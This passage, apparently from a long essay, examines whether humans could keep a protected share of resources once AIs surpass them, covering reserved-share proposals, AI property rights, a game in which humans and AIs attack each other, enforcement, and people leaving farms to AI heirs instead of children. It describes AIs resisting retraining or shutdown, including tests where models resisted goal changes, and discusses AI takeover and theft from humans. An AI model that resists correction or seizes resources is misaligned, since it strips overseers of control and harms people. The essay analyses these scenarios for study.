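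A quadrillionth for each of eight billion people adds up to less than a thousandth of one percent, well below policy C's 0.01%. Yet even a quadrillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 400 billion watts, while a person today uses about 2,500. The 10% share would be a thousand times larger than policy C's, and it is hard to see why a successionist who accepted C because it requires giving up almost nothing would also accept 10%.

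### Yudkowsky's objection about sunlight

Some people who want to build AI as fast as possible argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, answered them in 2024 by comparing the machines to Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. If Arnault's fortune were the Sun's output, the light that reaches Earth would be worth $77. Arnault could easily give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Machines that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would similarly lose only a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but if they cared about nothing that lives here, they would have no reason to accept even that loss.

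Yudkowsky argues that AI companies would not stop at machines content with less than all the sunlight. In his example, a company whose AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. Competition would continue until somebody made an AI that always had a use for more energy.

Readers objected that the comparison with Arnault is unfair. He has given about $100 million to charity. He can't give everybody $77, because that would take more than $600 billion, whereas the machines would only have to spare Earth. And humans would be asking to keep something they already have. But every earlier generation of machines could ask for a planet too, and a mind with no special interest in humans would have no reason to put humans first.

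Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already given a better reply. He points out that humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, and that humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed. He thinks it would be strange to be sure that an AI will care less than a trillionth as much about us as about everything else. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that an advanced civilisation could make human interference negligible using less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, even a very weak preference about humans would determine what happens to them.

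A trillionth of the Sun's output is about twenty times the energy that humanity uses now, but only about one part in 450 of the light that falls on Earth. It would power our machines but leave too little light to grow crops in the fields. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources would need resources from far beyond the solar system before that share was enough to leave Earth as it is.

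A weak preference might also be an unpleasant one, such as a slight enjoyment of having power over people. Nate Soares, who shares most of Yudkowsky's fears, adds that caring about somebody can take many forms. An AI might grant careless wishes that ruin the people who make them, or reshape humans into something it likes better. He admits that he would do something similar to fish. If he could satisfy every fish for $5, he would rather spend the money helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship. Christiano answers that most people would ask the fish, or in this case the humans, and stop if they objected. Even so, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

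Yudkowsky's objection does not refute Shulman and Bostrom, who never claim that indifferent machines would follow policy C on their own. They want people to arrange it in advance, partly by creating a large majority of digital minds that are happy and also want to protect the human share. Such minds are easier to design because looking after humans would hardly interfere with anything else they wanted.

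Barnett might object that this is like engineering a daughter to serve her parents. Shulman and Bostrom take the worry seriously but see two differences. A programmer has to give an AI some preferences, since there is no natural child to use as a default, and shaping them only slightly might leave the AI without inner conflict. Under policy C, the AI would also be free to do as it liked with 99.99% of everything. That seems closer to bringing up a child not to steal than to breeding a servant. But engineered consent is weak evidence that an arrangement is fair, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that it does not reliably protect an AI's interests.

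### Whether any reserved share is waste

A strict welfare maximiser has a different complaint. Suppose the human share has grown to equal today's whole economy. If a digital mind needs only 1/120 of the resources a human needs to stay alive, that share could support about a trillion digital minds. The maximiser would say that C sacrifices a trillion happy lives for the comfort of eight billion people, and that the number of lives lost is no smaller because the human share is only 0.01% of the total.

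Shulman and Bostrom answer mainly that we might be wrong about morality, or about which beings can benefit. If digital minds turned out to feel nothing, policy B would produce a universe without any well-being, while C would at least keep some people in it. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it should not persuade someone who only maximises expected welfare. If digital minds are 120 times as efficient as humans when they are conscious, giving them everything has the higher expected value unless their chance of being conscious is below one in 120. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this result, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

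Other theories of welfare offer humans only limited protection. Average utilitarians would replace humans with happier minds, since that raises the average. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off, would do the same, because ten new happy minds add more to their total than one human did. If morality is about making existing people happy rather than making new happy people, there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries. But once they exist, their interests count too, and this principle no longer protects humans.

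A view called group prioritarianism does reserve something. It gives extra weight to benefits for whichever group has less welfare in total, even if the individuals who receive them are not the worst off. Suppose digital minds get k times as much welfare from each unit of resources, humans receive a fraction x of the total, and the value of a group's welfare is its square root. The best division is the one that makes this as large as possible:

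√x + √(k(1 − x))

The human share is x = 1/(k + 1). If k is 1,000, humans should get about 0.1%. If k is 10,000, they should get about 0.01%, the share in policy C.

But the exact figure depends on using square roots. With logarithms, humans would get half of everything, however efficient the machines were. The result also depends on treating humans and digital minds as two groups. A maximiser who sees them as a single population of minds will get policy B again, and may suspect that humanists drew the line between the groups to get the answer they wanted.

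Maximisers still have a practical reason to agree to C while humans can stop them from getting anything. But C would be only a modus vivendi for them unless they also valued something besides the total. Shulman and Bostrom appeal to such values when they compare future humans with the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family, all of whom societies protect at considerable expense. Someone who thinks looking after the elderly is right, and not merely prudent, would not abandon them after finding a better use for the money. A successionist who felt the same way about humans would pass Rawls's test.

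### Land, energy and a place to live

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a way to support humans long before Shulman and Bostrom. In a 1995 Wired article recorded by Elon University, he predicted that automated industry would be so productive that retirement could begin at birth, with a tax on corporations paying everyone a lifetime pension. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said he expected this plan to develop gradually out of Social Security, the American state pension, which he thought would soon need money from company taxes anyway.

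Revenue from a tax on robot industry can grow with the machines' output, so governments would not have to guess how rich the future will be. But the tax pays people in money, and the valley's inhabitants could have plenty of money and too little land. Moravec also seems to have had doubts about how long the prosperity would last. According to Elon University, he predicted comfort and boundless plenty "at least for a while", provided people got the laws right.

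According to a 1999 review of *Robot* in The Futurist, the book's author, Hans Moravec, thought humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. A well-kept pet has food, medicine and a warm place to sleep, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has young. Protecting humans who wish to continue would have to include giving them both the income and control over these decisions.

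The first issue is land, because policy C sets the size of the humans' share but not its location. The machines could give humans their 0.01% of the solar system on Mars and still fully comply with the policy, much as the owners of the Sutherland estate offered their tenants plots on the coast. Under the clause against forced displacement, the share would have to include the places where people already live, unless they agreed to move. The farmers would also need the right to refuse a larger plot elsewhere.

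Energy is easier to supply, but a share of it is just as easy to define badly. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep all of humanity alive. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. That much energy would not grow crops, warm the seas or make it rain, and people could live on it only if machines fed them some other way. A reader commenting on *On Eating the Sun* predicts that most people would choose to stay on Earth in their current bodies, and that many would want children. A share that left Earth dark would not protect the life these people wanted to continue, even if it kept everyone alive.

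### Children and room to grow

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machines to become more intelligent than their makers, imagined "grandfather legislation" in a 1999 book to protect humans who decline to enhance themselves. A grandfather clause normally lets people who already have a right keep it when the rules change. If Kurzweil's law covered only the people alive when it passed, it would expire with the last of them, and the valley would empty just as it did when nobody could afford a child. To protect continuation, the law would have to grant a right that parents could pass on, as crofters could pass on their tenancies after 1886.

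Kurzweil's law and Moravec's pension would work best together. A farmer with a legal right to remain human may still be too poor to raise a child, and a farmer who has only the pension may have to move to a flat in the city.

No fixed share can support unlimited growth. At 1% a year, the human population would outgrow 220,000 Earths' worth of sunlight in about 1,240 years. If people lived longer, they would reach that limit sooner. If nobody died and every couple had two children, each generation would add as many people as the one before. The population would never exceed twice its starting size if nobody died but each couple had only one child.

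Humans who had asked digital minds to limit their copying could hardly claim a right to multiply without limit themselves, with resources taken from the machines. A fair arrangement might guarantee land and income for enough children to replace each generation, and let people have more if they found room within the human share. Families would still have to decide for themselves how many children each had, because machines that issued permits for births could end humanity by issuing none.

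### Self-government and the right to join or leave

If humans don't run the reserve's schools and settle its disputes themselves, the farmers really are like animals in a preserve. Self-government would also include deciding how to divide the share, since 0.01% for humanity could all go to one family's palace and leave the rest of the valley with nothing. But it would not give humans control over the world outside the reserve, and many humanists will think it too little without that.

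The share would have to lie outside ordinary politics, because digital minds with equal votes would soon be a majority large enough to vote it away. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that wars and revolutions could come much more often in a faster society. Suppose digital minds think a thousand times as fast as we do and have one revolution in every century of their own time. Humans would see one about every five weeks, or around 800 in an eighty-year life. Even if each had only a 1% chance of ending the human share, the chance of keeping it for a lifetime would be about one in 3,000. Leaving aside who could enforce it, the protection would have to be far more stable than any constitution in history.

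Some people in the valley will want to become posthuman, an option that Bostrom and Shulman's first minimum includes. Someone who uploads her mind could reasonably ask to keep her part of the share. She should not receive another part for every copy she makes, because her copies could soon own most of the valley. A rule like the one for votes would work here, with all her copies living on her original part.

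A real choice to leave also needs protection from pressure. Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards of consent and limits on people's contact with extremely persuasive AIs. These measures would partly address Jan Kulveit's worry that machines will talk people into giving up their future. But if the limits were too strict, the farmers' children would grow up knowing nothing of the outside world and could not choose to join it.

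The people who stay also depend on those who leave. If 3,990 of the valley's inhabitants uploaded themselves and took their portions with them, the last ten would have land, energy and a legal right to have children, but no teacher, no doctor and perhaps nobody to marry. Protecting their community as well as their lives would require keeping some of the share in the valley, however many people left.

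## Property rights for AIs as protection for humans

Any share of the world set aside for humans will need defending, and the judges, police and soldiers may eventually all be artificial. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared choosing what kind of robots to live among with choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she looks for neighbours who obey the law and leave her savings alone, and cares much less whether they share her opinions. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they owned, in a world they hardly understood.

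Shulman and Bostrom hoped for digital minds that would want to protect the human share. Hanson's robots need only find law useful for themselves, which is easier to hope for if nobody has managed to choose their goals. But the usefulness of law to robots doesn't yet explain why they would keep extending its protection to humans they no longer needed.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look to trade for the explanation. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A capable AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives humans a reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals.

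Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in an earlier draft of the article. Attacking means trying to permanently disable the other side. Attacks by humans include switching an AI off or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs do better by attacking whatever humans do, because they get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't attack and 1,000 instead of nothing if humans do. The same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

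A peace treaty would not help, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. Humans could promise not to switch AIs off, but they would be worse off for keeping the promise, so AIs would have little reason to believe it. Even if AIs did believe it, the promise might not be enough. Suppose humans make AIs work for them but treat them well enough to prevent a revolt. The AIs must then get more than the 1,000 points that a fight would bring them, and the humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. Both can have enough if there are 5,000 points to divide, but not if there are only 3,999.

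Ordinary contracts avoid these problems because they are small. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it cheated. In the draft, each completed exchange earns each side three points. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001 points, more than either could have won by attacking. AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which corporations already have. Attack is still the best reply to an attack, so peace also requires each side to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still profit by refusing them, to show that humans are committed to peace.

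The calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only mean more exchanges. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is very small. If each side values the next exchange 0.1% less than the present one, an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and attacking is the better choice. The series is worth more than 5,000 points only if the discount is below 0.06%. The figures are illustrative, and real trade could be worth far more than three points per exchange. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, for example, predicts that the same rights will bring better economic outcomes.

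But a 0.1% chance at each exchange that humans will have nothing left to sell lowers the value of trade as much as the discount does. A known end date would be worse. Each side would do best to attack once trade had stopped, so each would want to strike just before the last exchange. Expecting that, each would want to strike before the second-to-last exchange, and so on back to the present.

How long humans have something to sell depends on which resource AIs lack. If AIs lack chips, they may hire people to look after server racks, since people can live without chips. If they lack energy, human workers use up what the AIs need. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI would then want to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". The farming valley is closer to the second case, because the AIs want land and the farmers live off it. One remedy Salib and Goldstein propose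 is to forbid AIs to improve at tasks that humans still do better. This would keep people employed, but they admit that humanity would lose whatever the improved AIs could have sold it.

### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, tries to protect humans without relying on trade. He explained his proposal in February 2026 in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Under it, AIs with reasonably constant goals could refuse work, earn wages, and own land, shares and bonds. Humans could no longer own AIs, but they would keep their other property and could live on the income from it even if no AI ever wanted to hire them.

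In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that a seizure would make everyone else wonder whether they might be next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over most land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, so the collapse is weak evidence about what would happen if AIs robbed only humans.

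The argument for AIs starts with their differences in ability. Suppose there are three grades of AI, all more capable than humans. If the best AIs took everything humans owned because humans had become useless, the weakest AIs would see that the same could happen to them, since they too will become obsolete one day and want to live on their savings. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked about AIs so good that they would never become obsolete. Assadi replied that these might still fear a general strike. If they did 60% of the world's work and weaker AIs did the rest, robbing humans could make the weaker AIs unwilling to work.

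Assadi also describes how AIs would come to depend on human law. Machines are already far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so he expects the two to work together for a long time. During those years, AIs would build up savings and contracts under existing law. By the time they could manage without humans, the same law would protect their wealth.

Filan suggested that this might amount to a hidden ban on AI, because no company would pay to build a worker it could not own. Assadi answered that companies would train AIs that wanted to hand over their wages, which would give every company a reason to get its AIs' goals right. Filan pointed out that anyone who could do that could make AIs behave well without giving them property. Assadi agreed, provided that good behavior could be guaranteed forever. But he expects AIs' goals to drift over many generations, and wants property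 rights to be in place when they do.

He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He worries most about a single AI, or a tightly organised group, that outgrows the rest of the economy so quickly that it needs nobody else. Such an AI could take everything, because it wouldn't need the work of any other AIs that the theft might frighten.

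### Whether AIs could rob only humans

AIs' fear of losing their own property next protects humans only if AIs can't find a rule that targets humans but spares AIs. Filan proposed the obvious rule of taking property from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that this would alarm every AI that expected to stop producing. He also suggested that upgrades might let AIs keep producing indefinitely, and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan replied that AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, because their makers could design them for it. Even if humans could be upgraded, a farmer who had to rebuild her mind to keep her land would hardly be continuing as she wished.

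AIs could also protect only other AIs. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world do not lead to war, and that humans and AIs would by then belong to many of the same organisations. A difference in sophistication is not enough to cause conflict either. Amazon uses legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach could not follow, yet it doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks AIs are most likely to unite against humans if humans enslave them, since that would give them a common grievance.

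Other historical cases are less reassuring than the Alaskan example. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when loans fell due. English landowners could see that this precedent did not apply to them. The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi, because they had done much of what he recommends for AIs. They took up modern farming, signed treaties with the United States and adopted a government like its own. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration removed the Cherokees.

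Assadi blames the removal on racism and a lack of police, and argues that it was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west learned not to trust American promises. He is probably right about the tribes, but white Americans went on buying land and building factories. The people who feared the precedent were those whom the government might also class as Indians. For AI property rights to protect humans in this way, weaker AIs would have to believe that they had more in common with humans than with stronger AIs.

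Assadi's proposal would abolish one kind of property, since companies now own their AIs. On AXRP he compared this to the end of slavery, after which people kept their other possessions. But if investors can lose their AIs without fearing for their houses, AIs might also see humans lose their houses without fearing for the AIs' own savings. As a compromise, he raised the idea of letting companies keep a stake in the AIs they build, which could soften the loss.

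Filan also worried that many groups of AIs would all have to show restraint. Suppose there are 139 independent groups, and each has a 0.5% chance of trying to take something from humans. The chance that at least one will try is about 50%, and once one has succeeded, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

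### Partial theft, people without property, and taxes

Assadi's argument is mainly about losing everything, but he also discussed President Thomas Jefferson's earlier, milder policy towards the Cherokees and other tribes. If they gave up hunting for modern farming, they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could take the rest in exchange for ploughs and training. Assadi told AXRP that this was a semi-coerced sale, which he thought was economically rational but did not claim was just. He also said that after a war with AIs, humans might end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were supposed to get.

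The valley's four thousand inhabitants need exactly 800 hectares, a tenth of the land, to feed themselves. AIs could take the other 7,200 hectares and leave everyone alive and fed. This would plainly breach the ban on forced displacement, but AIs' fear of losing their own property might not prevent it, because only those that owned much more than they needed would have reason to worry about the precedent.

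Assadi's proposal makes no provision for people who own nothing. A tenant evicted from her field loses nothing that belonged to her, so her eviction gives an AI with savings no reason to fear for its own property. It may even reassure the AI, because the landlord's title has been upheld. Even killing her would give the AI reason to fear for its savings only if it took the killing as a sign that nobody was safe. The families whom Sellar removed from the Sutherland estate likewise had no title to the land. Machines that defended property perfectly could enforce the rents that drive such families out.

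Giving a person property before AIs take over could help her, if it were something nobody could seize, such as a share of land or company stock. She would then have a claim of the kind AIs want to protect. But she could still sell it, and her children would start with nothing unless they had shares too.

The alternative is to tax AIs and pay her an income. Assadi's compromise could also require AIs to pay their makers part of their wages, which Filan compared to a tax of about 10%, so Assadi does not treat every compulsory payment as theft. Salib and Goldstein warn that very heavy taxes would make AIs' rights worthless. They note that governments tax foreign companies without giving them a vote, but rarely tax them to ruin because the companies would stop trading. This would protect AIs less if they had nowhere else to trade.

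Whether a tax singles out humans or AIs probably matters more than its rate. Humans and AIs who own land would pay the same tax on its rent, as in the valley, where 10% was enough to return the cost of food land to its old level. A tax on AIs alone makes the distinction between humans and AIs that Assadi hopes nobody will make. AIs with a majority in parliament could later tax humans alone, lawfully and a little at a time. If humans saved none of their income, a 2% annual tax on their wealth would halve it in about 34 years without any AI having to seize a house.

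### Whether the rule also protects AIs

Filan asked Assadi why people still kill pigs when more powerful minds may one day treat people the same way. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about those minds, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He added that pigs don't follow any rule against killing. He said his argument would be much weaker if humans went around killing AIs. Humans who want the protection would therefore have to extend it to AIs.

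On AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib said that how AIs treat us will depend significantly on how we treat them. Matthew Barnett also supports AI rights on moral grounds, since he thinks it is wrong to deny a sophisticated mind its freedom because of what it is made of. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive and manipulate people, and that the rights would do little harm if AIs turned out to share human goals anyway.

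If a rule against coercion covered AIs, it would forbid much of what AI companies do now. They switch models off, retrain them and decide what they work on without asking them. A successionist who wants change to be voluntary, as Richard Sutton says he does, would need a reason to apply the rule only to humans. One possible reason is that present AIs may have no wishes that matter morally. That reason would not apply to a conscious mind with long-term plans, which is what many successionists hope to create.

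Many humanists refuse to accept limits on retraining and shutdown until AIs have proved safe. People use both to correct a machine that has gone wrong, and a right to refuse them would protect dangerous AIs along with harmless ones. Property rights could add to the danger, because a hostile AI could legally buy weapons, influence or the hardware to make itself more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would increase the danger if an AI used them to become so strong that it had nothing left to fear or gain from humans. They would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private.

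They also consider whether granting rights might be irreversible, and expect humans to withdraw the rights if AIs do something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. A humanist can answer that a patient AI would do nothing frightening until it was sure to succeed. In the same draft, they agree that the law should ideally delay powerful AI agents until people can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that governments everywhere will do this, so they propose rights.

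Barnett is also willing to move gradually, and to restrain AIs that do harm. He therefore disagrees with these humanists partly about the burden of proof. He would extend freedoms while watching how AIs behave, whereas they would wait for evidence of safety first. Their caution seems reasonable, because nobody can yet examine a finished AI and reliably determine its goals. But if that never becomes possible, they might wait forever, and AIs that did have interests would acquire the grievance Assadi fears. Humanists could reduce this danger by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy them. They could also begin by letting AIs earn wages and keep savings, which would reduce human control less than a right to refuse shutdown.

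### Who could enforce the minimum guarantee

Courts are the obvious enforcers as long as humans run them. Salib and Goldstein argue that owning property would make legal duties on AIs effective, since an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway has nothing more to lose. A court could fine a rich AI that evicted farmers from their land, and set the fine well above the land's value.

Once AIs were stronger than the courts, humans would need another way to deter breaches. In the draft, Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Either might deter an attempt to kill everyone. Neither would do much to protect the valley, because nobody would destroy the world's chip factories over four thousand farmers, and the AIs would know it. They could take one valley after another without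 ever giving humans enough reason to use the device. The AIs would also have good reason to disable the device.

Even so, a small chance of winning a war could secure a small share. In one of the draft's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting and should refuse a settlement that offers less. If humans had a 1% chance, they could expect 0.8%. Fighting would be worth the same as the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise if humans had a one in 8,000 chance of winning. The calculation assumes that people care only about the average result, and most would not risk their children's lives on odds like these. Such a settlement also depends closely on the balance of power, since AIs have reason to offer less as humans grow weaker.

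Assadi's mechanism does not have this weakness. Other AIs would enforce it for their own protection, so it could outlast any human ability to fight. But they would enforce only the rules they needed themselves, such as those that secure title to property. They would have little use for a rule that let poor tenants stay on valuable land, or for a school in the valley. For these parts of the guarantee, humans would need AIs that cared about the purpose of the rule.

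### A bargain among AIs

Rawls's test is whether the stronger side would keep the rules once it could safely break them. The AIs that Salib and Goldstein describe would not, because they keep the peace for the sake of trade and would attack once humans had nothing to offer. Assadi writes that secure property does not depend on affection, shared values or the balance of hard power. He may be right that it doesn't depend on how strong humans are, but it does depend on AIs needing and fearing one another. The arrangement is therefore a modus vivendi among the AIs. Humans are not really a party to it, and the AIs spare them because robbing them would set a bad precedent.

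AIs that had respected human property for generations out of self-interest might come to think it wrong to do otherwise, just as the Catholic Church eventually found reasons of its own for a toleration it had once opposed. But the incentives don't guarantee this. An AI that could take the valley without any other AI finding out would set no example for others, so only a belief that the farmers had a right to their land would stop it.

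## People who choose AI heirs instead of children

Suppose the AIs in a valley respect every title deed and never raise a rent. A farming couple in their thirties still decide not to have a child, because they have lived for years with an AI they admire and want to leave it the farm. If enough couples did the same, the valley would empty of humans even though nobody had taken anything from them.

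An online commenter, replying to an essay against successionism, imagined people who find their own copy of some future AI model so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they prefer it to themselves or to any child they might have, and who let it carry on as their descendant. They would be acting on ordinary feelings about someone they know, not on a theory about maximising something. The commenter then asked why someone who expects to hold this view correctly in fifty years, without having been tricked or addicted, should not adopt it now. But a person can expect years with a charming companion to change her mind without expecting her new view to be closer to the truth.

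John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, gives a less personal reason. He thinks our lives get part of their meaning from the expectation that others will continue our science, our art and our efforts to relieve suffering after we die. Artificial offspring who shared these aims but resisted disease might pursue them more reliably than human children. Danaher says other duties might outweigh this reason, and he allows for "two parallel tracks", with human and artificial offspring side by side. The valley empties only if people have limited time and money for offspring and spend it all on artificial ones.

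The AIs may also want more than an inheritance. Another online essay distinguishes digital servants, which are content to be owned and switched off, from digital minds that want to run their own lives. Companies might build the second kind because customers find a devoted servant inauthentic, or because people want a digital child or a copy of a dead relative. If such minds asked for wages and votes, humans might grant them out of conscience. The minds could then outnumber and outearn humans, and even with human values they might decide that humans used too many resources. The essay calls this kind of replacement semi-voluntary. A voter who gives her companion a right not to be switched off has agreed only to that right, not to the replacement of humanity. The farming couple at least know that they will have no child, but they too have decided only about their own family, not about whether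 humanity should end.

### Shiller's case for petering out

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity as a whole has a strong moral reason to do what the couple are doing. He assumes we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and decline with age.

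He also assumes the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we ought to give later generations much better lives whenever we can do so without much sacrifice, even if different individuals would then come to exist. Since land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than ours, he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave these resources to them.

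Shiller defends the principle with the example of climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. Yet a different energy policy would lead to different people being born, so the people living on the hotter planet could not complain that we had made their lives worse. If heating the planet is still wrong, Shiller argues, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. In that case we should also have a reason to choose the better future when doing so requires little sacrifice. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so if we counted only the harms, we would have to reject almost all of them.

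A critic could accept the judgement about the climate and still see no reason to replace fairly happy humans with ecstatic machines. She might hold that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, but that it is bad for nobody if a blissful life never begins. She could still weigh a policy's benefits against its harms for the people who will actually live.

Shiller does not want to force extinction on living people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Artificial creatures could replace humans over the generations, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last until humanity died out. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny. Shiller doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say. He leaves open whether it would be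 wrong to refuse, and claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

His principle depends on the sacrifice being small. Going without a child is a heavy sacrifice for a couple who long for one, so the principle gives them little reason to do it. His argument therefore weakens the more people want to continue, unless somebody can persuade them to stop wanting to.

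He also does not think consent is what makes extinction good. In a footnote he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures, and animals cannot consent. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that we could keep a "token number" of people in small communities. That would preserve the species, but the number kept would depend on how much variety the world needed, whereas the minimum guarantee covers everyone who wants to go on.

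### Ten generations at one child per woman

Leaving migration aside, a population keeps its size in the long run if women have 2.1 children each on average. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world average at 2.3. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, which no war or pandemic ever caused. They found the fall in fertility concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy.

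If AI heirs brought the average down to about one child per woman, each generation would be roughly half the size of the one before. The world had nearly 8.2 billion people in mid-2024, according to figures published by Scoop, a news site. The table starts from that number and compares a world in which everyone follows this trend with one in which 1% of people keep having children at replacement level.

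| Generations from now | Everyone at one child per woman | The 99% at one child per woman | The 1% at replacement | Total with the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 billion | 8.1 billion | 82 million | 8.2 billion |
| 5 | 256 million | 254 million | 82 million | 336 million |
| 7 | 64 million | 63 million | 82 million | 145 million |
| 10 | 8 million | 8 million | 82 million | 90 million |

Ten generations take about 300 years. If everyone followed the trend, the population would halve each generation and fall to one person after about 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

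The table simplifies in two ways. First, several generations are alive at once and many young people have yet to become parents, so the population falls later than births do. *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, from Economics Observatory, explains that this is why the United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s. Second, the table halves the population each generation, but one child per woman is slightly less than half of 2.1. The exact ratio would leave about 5 million people after ten generations instead of 8 million. Some places have even lower rates. Singapore recorded 0.87 children per woman in 2025, and if the whole world did the same, about 1.2 million people would remain.

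By the seventh generation, the families that kept having children, originally 1% of the population, outnumber everyone else. After that, the survival of the species depends on whether those families can continue, and what the other 99% do makes little difference. The families need land, income and a community, which a reserved share might provide. If a guarantee left them out, the popular choice of AI heirs instead of children would lead to human extinction.

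### What the couple would need to know

The couple's decision is good evidence of consent only if they understood what they were choosing. They believe their AI is compassionate, and they may care a great deal whether it feels anything.

Danaher would have them judge whether artificial offspring have feelings as they judge other people, by behaviour. We can never observe another human's experiences either, so he thinks the possibility of unfeeling artificial offspring should worry us no more than the possibility of unfeeling human ones. But with other humans we have evidence beyond behaviour, because they have brains like ours. An AI that learned to talk from human writing might describe feelings whether or not it had any, and its maker may profit from the description. In October 2024 the companion app Replika claimed to want self-determination when asked, but did not consistently insist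 on it.

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed preparing AI successors in case a catastrophe destroys humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, suggests that few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even one who wrote or played the piano superbly, and that a world of unconscious successors probably wouldn't have much value. If a couple agreed with this but left their farm to an AI that felt nothing, they would have chosen by mistake. They don't need certainty to choose freely, but someone should tell them that nobody can yet establish whether an AI feels anything.

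### Whether they could change their minds

A woman who names an AI as her heir at thirty can still decide to have a child at thirty-five, but probably not at fifty-five. Whole societies also find it hard to raise birth rates once they have fallen. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion (about $5.5 billion) to encouraging marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, but births there have fallen below 30,000 a year for the first time. The deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that over time the trend would be "practically impossible to reverse".

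Humanity could reverse course as long as some people kept having children. If the 82 million averaged three children per woman, their descendants would number about 2.9 billion after ten generations. People who choose AI heirs therefore have their own reason to protect those who don't, since protecting them keeps the choice from being final for the species. The growing minority would need more room, though, which the AI heirs might already be using by then.

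### When a child costs too much

An AI heir will probably be cheaper than a child, but that alone does not make the choice unfree. A couple who could comfortably afford a child, but would rather have the AI and spend the savings on travel, are choosing freely. By Olsaretti's standard, a couple who choose the AI because they cannot afford to house a child do not choose voluntarily, since they have no acceptable alternative.

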